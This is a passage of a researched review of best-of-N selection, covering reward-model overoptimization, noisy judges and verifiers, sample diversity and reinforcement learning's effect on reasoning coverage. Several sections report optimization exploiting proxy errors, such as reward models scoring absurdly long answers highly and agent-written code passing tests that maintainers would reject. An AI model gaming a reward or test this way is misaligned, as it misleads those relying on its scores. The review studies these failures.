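The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL and two constants a and b that depend on the reward model, its gain followed

R = d·(a − b·d).

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The first term closely matches the formula for normal errors, because e_N is between 1.30 and 1.36 times √KL for every N from 10 to a million. The constant b measures the departure from that formula and produces a gradual decline. If the gain peaks at N = 100, about 74% of the peak gain remains at N = 10,000, and it takes roughly 5 million samples to lose it all.

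Independent normal errors cannot produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to what they call "extremal Goodhart", in which selection finds outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are less accurate. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error depends on quality, since the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the models they tested.

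Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The experiment's main limitation is that its gold standard was also a reward model, so the experiment could not detect errors that the gold model shared with the smaller ones or differences between the gold model's scores and what people want.

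Aouad and colleagues extended this work in 2026 by relating the best achievable gain to the number of comparisons M. In their theory, with normally distributed quality, the gain cannot exceed

σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For small N, the limit comes from the number of samples. Once N is well above pM, it comes from what the comparisons can reveal, and further samples cannot raise it. The bound does not predict a decline, because it covers selectors that make the best possible use of the comparisons. Their trained reward models followed the predicted growth with M even when random noise had reversed about a third of the preference labels.

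### A judge with the wrong target

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. A trained predictor estimates a number, and its k sampled predictions are normal with standard deviation s around a mean that is off by Δ. A judge scores each prediction by its squared distance from the judge's own estimate. If that estimate is exactly right, the expected squared error of the best of k is, for large k,

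(πs²/k²)·e^(Δ²/s²).

The law for quality with a ceiling applies here, because no prediction can be better than exactly right. Doubling k divides the squared error by four. To reach the same accuracy as an unbiased predictor, one that is off by 2s needs about seven times as many samples, and one that is off by 3s needs 90 times as many.

The 1/k² rate requires the answer to be a single number. More generally, if the density of predictions at a small distance r from the truth is proportional to r^β, the squared error falls as k^(−2/(1+β)). An answer with ten independent numerical parts has β = 9, so the squared error falls as k^(−0.2), and reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many samples.

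When a judge has the wrong target, a moderate k can be the best choice. Suppose the predictions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the truth is 1, and the judge picks the prediction closest to 3. With a single prediction, the expected squared error is 2. With four, the judge usually picks the largest, which averages 1.03, and the error falls to about 0.5. With unlimited predictions, the judge finds one at 3 and the error rises to 4. The best k therefore depends on how far the judge's target is from the truth, and the judge's own scores don't measure that distance.

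Halder and Pehlevan also study softer selection, in which the judge picks an output at random but favours higher scores, and a temperature T sets how strongly it favours them. With a flawed judge, an intermediate temperature is best. Even when the true target is available, scoring against a slightly wrong one may work better, because a target set beyond the true one compensates for both the predictor's bias and the weak selection.

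Halder and Pehlevan compared their theory with language models by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer GSM8K problems. With Mistral-7B as a weak judge, accuracy was highest at a finite k and an intermediate temperature. With a specialised reward model that checks each step of the reasoning, the error rate fell roughly as a power of k, but the exponent differed from 2. They describe the agreement as qualitative. Their theory does not settle what happens with heavy-tailed predictions.

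### Adjusting caution to the tail

If the right amount of selection depends on the tail, a selector could estimate the tail for each prompt and adjust. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a method that does this. It draws N responses, converts their scores r to a scale from 0 to 1, and picks one at random with probability proportional to

(1 + (h − 1)·r/T)^(1/(h−1)),

where h is between 1 and 2 and controls caution. With T = 0.1, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when h is close to 1. The ratio is only 2.9 at h = 1.5 and 1.8 at h = 2.

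To set h, the method applies a version of the Hill estimator to the gaps between the highest scores and the maximum possible score. It assumes that the share of responses within a small distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), and it increases h towards 2 as the estimated κ grows. Because all the scores have a ceiling, all these tails are light in standard terms, with a tail index of −κ, although Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail. A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, not that a few score far above the rest. The results on Pareto errors therefore do not justify the method, which relies on a separate bound on how much worse the selected response may be than the ideal one.

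Hsu and colleagues tested three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and up to 1,024 samples per prompt. Ordinary best-of-N typically improved at first and then got worse as N grew. A fixed cautious rule, equivalent to h = 2, avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and that the formula linking it to h is a heuristic.

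A more basic problem is that the method measures the tail of the scores, which combine quality and error. A few scores far above the rest may come from outstanding outputs, which would justify strong selection, or from large errors, which would justify caution. Telling these cases apart requires checking the true quality of some top-scoring outputs.

*Sample, Don't Search* instead introduces QAlign, a method that fixes the strength of selection in advance. Best-of-N favours high scores more strongly as N grows, so extra computation keeps changing the distribution of winners. QAlign repeatedly rewrites the end of a response from a random point and accepts or rejects the new version according to its score. The final answer is the most common one among the accepted responses. More computation brings the results closer to a fixed target distribution. In the paper's tests, QAlign kept improving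 with more computation where best-of-N got worse.

Compressing the scores, for instance with a function that levels off at high values, does not change which output is selected. Combining several scores can help. If three reward models make independent errors with a Pareto tail of index α, the error of their median has a tail of index 2α, because two of the three must be badly wrong at once. But reward models trained on similar data may share their errors, and the median then helps much less.

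## When wrong answers can outscore right ones

For answers that are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues model best-of-N as a comparison of two maxima, the highest score among the right answers and the highest among the wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds when the first is larger. If each of N answers is right with probability p, a batch contains about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Pass@k is an upper bound on a selector's accuracy, which the selector reaches only if right answers always outscore wrong ones.

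### Means matter first and spreads later

With two samples, both are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case the selector succeeds with probability A, the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Going from one sample to two therefore changes the success rate by

p² + 2p(1 − p)A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

so a second sample helps if A is above one half. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. Then A is above one half when μ_c is greater than μ_w.

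For large N, the highest score in each group is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N). The mean μ stays fixed while the second term grows with N, so the highest score overall eventually comes from the group with the larger spread σ, even if that group has a lower mean and its answers are rare. Comparing the two groups' means and spreads gives four patterns.

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Success rate as N grows |
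|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | falls towards zero |

When the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean also produces the top-scoring answer as the number of samples grows. If the two distributions are identical, the success rate stays at p.

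The same comparison applies to other kinds of tail. If both groups have Pareto tails, the group with the smaller α eventually produces the highest score as the number of samples grows. Heavy-tailed errors can ruin selection on numerical quality, but a heavy tail in the scores does no harm here if it comes from the right answers.

### The turnover point

In the third pattern, Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

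μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln N) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln N).

Solving for N gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, a gap of 1 between the means gives n* = e², or about 7 samples, and a gap of 2 gives e⁸, or about 3,000. The estimate is very sensitive to the spreads. Lowering σ_w to 1.4 would raise the second figure to about 270,000.

Yano and colleagues note that n* marks a crossover between the two maxima and need not be the best number of samples. Suppose half of all answers are right. For a gap of 1, direct calculation shows that the success rate is highest at about 5 samples, close to the formula's 7. But the difference can be large. For a gap of 2, the success rate peaks at about 87% near 25 samples, drops to 72% by 3,000, and falls back to 50%, the rate for a single sample, at around 45,000.

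The peak comes so early because the share of right answers is highest at a particular score. In the second example, that score is 1.6 above the right answers' mean, and 88% of the answers with that score are right. With enough samples, the winning score rises well past this level, where answers are less likely to be right.

### Why the error falls slowly

If the right answers' scores have the larger spread, success approaches 100%. With an exact verifier, the chance of failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially because a single right answer is enough. With a fallible score, each batch also brings more wrong answers, and any one of them can cause a failure if its score is unusually high.

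The rate follows from the normal tail. Let r = σ_c/σ_w, and suppose the two means are equal. The best of Np right answers scores about √(2 ln N) of its own standard deviations above the mean, which is r√(2 ln N) standard deviations on the wrong answers' scale. Apart from logarithmic factors, a single wrong answer exceeds this level with probability N^(−r²). There are about N wrong answers, so the chance that at least one of them wins is roughly

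N · N^(−r²) = N^(−(r² − 1)).

Yano and colleagues use the Gumbel approximation in their main text and get a different exponent, 2(r − 1). In the appendix, they repeat the calculation without that approximation and get r² − 1, along with the logarithmic factors and a correction for any difference between the means. The appendix's exponent is correct for large N, because the Gumbel approximation overstates the chance of extreme scores among the wrong answers.

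The two exponents differ by (r − 1)², so they are nearly equal when the spreads are similar. At r = 2 they are 3 and 2, so ten times as many samples divides the error by about 1,000 instead of 100.

With equal spreads, the error falls more slowly than any power of N. If the means are one standard deviation apart and half of the answers are right, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 only cuts the error to about a quarter.

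### Scores from six reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the answers that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. The data cover 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers each. Six leading reward models scored the answers, and the team simulated best-of-N by drawing batches from each pair's answers 1,000 times.

The reported scores cover three combinations of benchmark and generator. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71% met the conditions for a success rate that first rises and then falls.

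That figure probably overstates the danger. For the four reward models with full tables, average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples, so the turnover may lie beyond that point for many problems. Variance is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail, because it counts very low scores as well as very high ones, and a wrong answer with a very low score won't be selected. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models.

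The team also used n* to decide when to stop sampling. At run time nobody knows which answers are right, so their method:

1. draws at least 32 answers and fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores;
2. treats the component with the higher mean as the right answers;
3. stops if the other component has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of samples already drawn.

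With a budget of 8,192 samples and three of the reward models, this saved 21% to 28% of the samples and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a fourth reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, it saved 32% and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%.

On the problems where more samples eventually hurt, early stopping reduced the decline in accuracy but did not prevent it. With the Allen Institute's model, accuracy on these problems fell from 19.0% at 32 samples to 5.7% at 8,192 without early stopping, and to 11.6% with it. One likely reason is that n* can come long after accuracy peaks. The results for the largest N also depend on few answers per problem, since more than half of the batches of 8,192 drawn from a pool of 10,000 contain the same top-scoring answer.

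### What the ROC curve determines

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contest without assuming any particular distribution. For a given score threshold, t is the share of right answers that score above it and f is the share of wrong answers that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic, a term from radar) plots t against f for every threshold.

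If scores have no ties, the curve and p together determine the accuracy of best-of-N:

1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))]^(N−1) df.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold corresponding to f. The integral therefore gives the chance that a particular wrong answer outscores the N − 1 others. Multiplying it by N(1 − p) gives the chance that the highest-scoring answer is wrong.

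For N = 2, accuracy depends on the area under the curve, which equals the probability A from earlier. For very large N, only the strictest thresholds matter, and these correspond to the corner of the curve where f and t are both near zero. If the curve starts at this corner with slope s, accuracy approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

With p = 20% and a slope of 10, the limit is 71%. For the normally distributed scores above, the limit is 100% when right answers have the larger spread, because the slope is infinite, and 0% when wrong answers do, because the slope is zero.

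Results at low compute therefore do not predict results at high compute. Suppose one wrong answer in a million receives a higher score than everything else. Experiments with 100 samples will almost never include such an answer, but with 100 million samples, one will almost certainly have the top score. More generally, Dorner and colleagues prove that for any scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples n, other scorers exist that match it as closely as you like up to n. As the number of samples grows further, accuracy tends to zero for some of these scorers and to 100% for others.

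If we also assume that a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, the ROC curve is concave and accuracy never falls as N grows. But accuracy could still plateau early and then rise to perfect later.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered a GSM8K question and several language models scored its answers. Best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for all the scorers up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low compute but different accuracy at higher compute. The formula closely predicted the curves for individual questions. But Dorner and colleagues estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 responses that they used to simulate best-of-N, so this match checks the algebra but is little evidence that the formula can forecast accuracy.

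They also compare best-of-N with *rejection sampling*, which draws answers one at a time and keeps the first to pass a threshold. For a concave curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. With an exact verifier and p = 50%, rejection sampling takes two samples on average and is always right, while the best of two is right 75% of the time. Both methods approach the same limit.

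### Checks that only pass or fail

Unit tests and many language-model judges give only a verdict, which fixes a single pair of values for t and f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the success rate when the system picks at random among the answers that pass and fails if none do:

[tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] · [1 − (1 − tp − f(1 − p))^N].

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are right, which sets a ceiling. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. A verifier that rejects 90% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one has a ceiling of 100%, though it needs about ten times as many samples. By contrast, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 69% on a problem where 20% of sampled answers are right, and only 8% on one where 1% are right.

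False acceptances are therefore most common on hard problems, where repeated sampling is most useful. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts recheck mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems where an answer passed within two attempts, the experts judged 28% of the accepted answers to be false positives. The share rose to 35% for problems that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language-model judges found far fewer false positives, 24% and 13% in the hardest group.

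*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much even a small grader error rate can reduce accuracy. A small language model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each and was right 20.9% of the time. Selecting answers with a perfect grader gave 77.2%, equal to pass@32. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts at random reduced this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 28.7%. A majority vote, which needs no grader, gave 45.5%. A grader that checked only the format of the answer gave 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

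### Combining several weak scorers

If one scorer isn't reliable enough, the obvious remedy is to use several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

Estimating those weights normally takes many labelled answers, but Weaver needs few because it uses the rates at which pairs of verifiers agree. If two verifiers' mistakes are independent given whether an answer is right, the rate at which both accept depends only on their individual accuracies and the share of right answers. Weaver estimates that share from a labelled sample of about 1% of the data. It then finds the accuracies that best fit the agreement rates across all pairs and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each answer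 is right.

The team drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Pass@100 | 91.9% |

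Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, so the team trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combined score. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by more than 99.9%.

The benefit may not carry over to every setting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% for Weaver on the hardest subset of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested Weaver's published scores on a larger set of GPQA questions answered by an older Llama model, and the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time. A single call to a randomly chosen judge did better, at 46% to 49%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Weaver's scores clearly outperformed the judges. The two GPQA results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different question sets and generators, but they are a good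 reason to test a combined scorer on the intended task.

Shared mistakes limit how much combining judges can help. In the same data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine calls barely changed accuracy on MATH-500. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

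### Counting the winners

Another way to improve selection is to look for agreement among high-scoring answers. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that the output of best-of-N is random. Suppose that output is right 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 15% of the time. One run is then usually wrong, but the most common result over many runs is right.

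Many full runs would take too much compute, so the method reuses one batch of N answers. It repeatedly draws m answers from the batch, with replacement, and records the highest-scoring one each time. It then chooses the answer recorded most often.

The subsets have to be much smaller than the batch. If the subset size m equals the batch size N, the top-scoring answer appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins all of those, so the method reproduces best-of-N. Setting m to √N, which gives subsets of 11 when N = 128, worked nearly as well as choosing m adaptively.

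The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B and one of the reward models, it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 62.9%. Most of this gain came from voting, since an ordinary majority vote reached 60.7% and a vote weighted by reward also reached 62.9%. In another combination, the method reached 70.0%, compared with 67.5% for the weighted vote and 64.0% for best-of-N.

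Counting winners helps only if the right answer is the most common winner. If a wrong answer wins more often, counting leads to consistent failure on a question that would otherwise sometimes be answered correctly. The method also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it is of little use for essays or long programs.

### Proof checkers and tests

A proof checker such as Lean prevents wrong answers from outscoring right ones, because a wrong proof cannot pass. Coverage then limits accuracy, and more samples can only help. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Lean can't process every mathematical proof. It also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

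Software tests are less exact, since they check a program on a limited set of cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured how often wrong programs passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using a more extensive set of tests to judge correctness. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A test suite that catches nearly all of one model's mistakes can therefore severely limit what a better model gains from repeated sampling.

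Tests also miss qualities that matter to the people who maintain the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on the models, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their code after feedback.

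Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), which explains why the company dropped the benchmark, describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write such tests to check one specific change, which another correct solution may not match. Like the FrontierMath problems with wrong answer keys, these problems can look impossible no matter how many samples a model draws.

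## Samples that resemble one another

The growth laws leave out what answers to the same prompt have in common, such as a bad approach. A simple model splits the quality of sample i into a part that all the samples share and a part of its own:

X_i = μ + σ·(√ρ·C + √(1 − ρ)·E_i),

where C and all the E_i are independent standard normal variables. Each sample still has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two samples have correlation ρ. (For noisy selectors, ρ meant the correlation between score and quality, which is a different quantity.) C moves all N samples up or down together, so it has no effect on which one is best, and it averages zero over many runs. Only the E_i contribute to the benefit of choosing:

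expected gain = √(1 − ρ)·σ·e_N.

For a given correlation ρ between samples, the gain from taking the best of N samples shrinks by the same proportion for every N. At ρ = 0.5, the gain is 71% of what it would be with independent samples.

The loss looks larger when measured in samples. The *effective number of samples* is the number of independent draws that would have the same expected maximum. Here it grows roughly as N^(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.5, a hundred samples are equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about 2,000.

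A forecaster who estimates σ from a pool of answers to many prompts needs to multiply it by the discount factor √(1 − ρ), because ρ is the share of the pool's variance that lies between prompts and 1 − ρ is the share within a single prompt. If σ was measured from repeated answers to one prompt, it already excludes the variance between prompts, and multiplying by the factor would apply the discount twice.

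The shared part, C, also makes the result harder to predict. The best of a million independent normal samples varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25σ. At ρ = 0.5 this rises to 0.73σ, because extra samples do not average out C.

Spreading the samples over several prompts recovers most of the gain lost to correlation. Suppose answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 and answers to different prompts are uncorrelated. The best of a hundred samples is then on average 1.77σ above the mean if all come from one prompt, about 2.36σ if ten come from each of ten prompts, and the full 2.51σ if each comes from a different prompt.

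### Duplicates

Correlation of this kind slows the growth of the maximum but never stops it. Duplicates can. If a generator has only K distinct outputs, the best of any number of samples is no better than the best of those K. When all K are equally likely, N samples contain on average

K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N)

distinct ones. With K = 200, that is 79 after a hundred samples and 199 after a thousand, and from then on sampling is almost pure waste.

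For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics, planning to rank them and keep the best. They converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and the number of non-duplicates levelled off as generation continued.

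How much those duplicates lower the quality of the best idea depends on the tail. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 200 independent ideas is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.62 for the best of 4,000. With a Pareto tail and α = 2, the best of 200 is less than a quarter as good as the best of 4,000. Both comparisons assume that duplicates of an idea are equally good, which is probably too pessimistic, since two ideas with similar wording can differ in the detail that decides whether they work.

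*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study, with 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and the ideas covered 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind. Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance between the embeddings of two ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers that the runs started from. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas posed a research question absent from their starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

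Duplicates barely change the average distance between ideas, so a difference of only 7.5% can occur alongside a duplicate rate of 95%. If 4,000 ideas consisted of 200 distinct ones repeated 20 times each, only about one pair in 200 would be a pair of copies, and the average distance would fall by about 0.5%. The breadth figures are therefore a poor guide to the effective number of samples.

Breadth also doesn't indicate quality. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest ideas of the five models (0.518) and the highest score for likely impact, matching that of later human papers. The impact score is the average citation record of the 20 human papers nearest to each idea. It predicts a paper's own citations only weakly (rank correlation 0.155), and averaging over 20 neighbours hides the rare outstanding idea that best-of-N is meant to find.

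### Does variety improve results?

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested whether agents with more varied ideas do better on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its entry beats a set share of the human ones. Across 11,000 runs with six language models, agents whose first ideas covered a wider range of model types won more medals (r = 0.57). This is weak evidence that variety itself helps, because the stronger language models also had more varied ideas.

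The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with a single model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions, altering the normal prompts to ask for similar ideas instead of varied ones. With the altered prompts, the five initial ideas used at most two model types in 70% of competitions, up from 40% with the normal prompts. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

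About half of that decline came from two competitions, both on converting written text to its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying the same model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had also tried something else. The low-variety agents' reliance on T5 is an example of the shared component C, because one bad approach made all their attempts fail.

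By contrast, *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and reports no significant association between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final performance. Early convergence and a focused direction of search did predict success. The two results can both be right. Variety protects against an approach that fails outright, so it should matter less to agents that can get most approaches to work. With only six agents, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect.

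### The law of distinct discoveries

Real generators are neither perfectly varied nor limited to K equally likely outputs. They produce a few things often and many things rarely. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse systems that generate candidates, verify them, store the ones that pass and retrain on the store. They assume that accepted valid samples follow Zipf's law, so that the j-th most common discovery turns up with probability proportional to j^(−α), for some α above 1. (This α describes how often discoveries recur, not the tail of their quality.)

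Among E accepted valid samples, the discovery at rank j appears a number of times proportional to E·j^(−α). It has probably appeared if that number is above 1, which holds for ranks up to about E^(1/α). Some rarer discoveries also appear, and their number is of the same order. The number of distinct discoveries therefore grows as E^(1/α), and finding D of them takes a number of samples proportional to D^α. With α = 2, a million valid samples contain about 1,400 distinct discoveries, and finding twice as many takes four million samples.

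If we assume that a discovery's quality is unrelated to how common it is, the best of E samples is the best of roughly E^(1/α) independent draws. When quality is normally distributed and E is large, the gain is multiplied by √(1/α), the same reduction that a common correlation of 1 − 1/α between samples would cause. When quality has a power-law tail, the growth exponent is divided by α, so at α = 2 a maximum that would have grown as the square root of E grows only as the fourth root. The assumption may well be wrong, since the rare ideas could be the best ones or the worst.

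The Zipf tail is an assumption, and generators may not have one. The count of 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 is consistent with an α of about 1.6. With that α, the number of distinct ideas should have risen by more than half between the 2,000th idea and the 4,000th, but Si and colleagues saw it level off.

Repetition also makes a verifier's mistakes more harmful. Suppose that half of all samples are invalid, 1% are valid and new, and the verifier passes every valid sample and 2% of the invalid ones. Half of the new entries in the store are then false. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 0.1% of samples are valid and new, the same verifier adds ten false entries to the store for every true one.

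Retraining can make the repetition worse. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, each round of retraining favours stored discoveries over undiscovered ones by a constant factor. The chance of generating an undiscovered item can then shrink so fast that the system may never find it, even after unlimited rounds. Anchoring every update to a fixed starting distribution prevents this by keeping each item's probability within a constant factor of its original value.

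### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can reach?

Developers of reasoning models use a similar loop, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful responses more likely. This usually raises the success rate on the first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how it affects pass@k when k is large.

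One study compared trained models with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models were ahead with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, since the base model gave at least one response with valid reasoning on 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved.

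Training moved many problems towards a success rate of 100%, but it also increased the number with no successes. The average success rate was therefore high even though more problems had p near 0, and these problems determine coverage at large k.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Todd Zhou (2026) traces the loss to problems the base model rarely solves. Training typically draws a small group of responses per problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If each response has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct response 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from it. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same network, and the rare correct approach may disappear before training samples it.

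*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem about a model that chooses among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose strategy A always solves 80% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 20%, and the base model picks each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. Training that raises A's share to 95% lifts pass@1 to 77%. But each attempt at one of B's problems now has only a 5% chance of success, so pass@10 drops from 99.9% to 88%. The base model has the higher pass@k from three attempts onwards.

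Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any gain in pass@1 must lower success on at least one problem. The base model is certain to beat the trained model at large k only if, in addition, its hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the range of problems a model can solve. The theorem doesn't establish this for real models, because it assumes fixed strategies with fixed success rates, and the dispute is over whether training can create or improve strategies.

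Several recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar expansion on tasks where an agent must combine several uses of a search tool. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

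The newest results on ordinary mathematics and physics are closer to Yue's. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models. Most of the gain came from finishing within the token limit or getting answers right more reliably. Problems that the starting model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning raised a small model's pass@256 from 57.8% to 60.0% on 90 competition problems, a difference of two problems. A curriculum that added guidance from a teacher model reached 70.0%.

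The best attempt to reconcile the two sides is a controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, but it did improve it on longer problems, by up to 42%, provided that the reinforcement learning used problems just beyond the familiar range, at 11 to 14 steps. This would explain why coverage improves for specifications and tool use but hardly at all for standard mathematics, which is already common in base models' training data. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and nobody can check a large model's training data so precisely.

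The narrowing is also partly avoidable. Todd Zhou drew eight responses per problem from the base model. Where all eight failed, Zhou replaced the usual training on that problem with a penalty for drifting from the base model. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and coverage at 256 attempts compared with ordinary training. The penalty works like anchoring in *NOVA*, but is applied one problem at a time.

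### Restoring variety, and what it costs

The easiest setting to change is the *temperature*, which controls how evenly the software spreads its choices over the possible next tokens. Changing it has helped little, perhaps because random choices of words need not produce a different plan. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its output was as random as the base model's, coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Audran-Reiss and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.05 to 2 and found medal rates between 44% and 46%.

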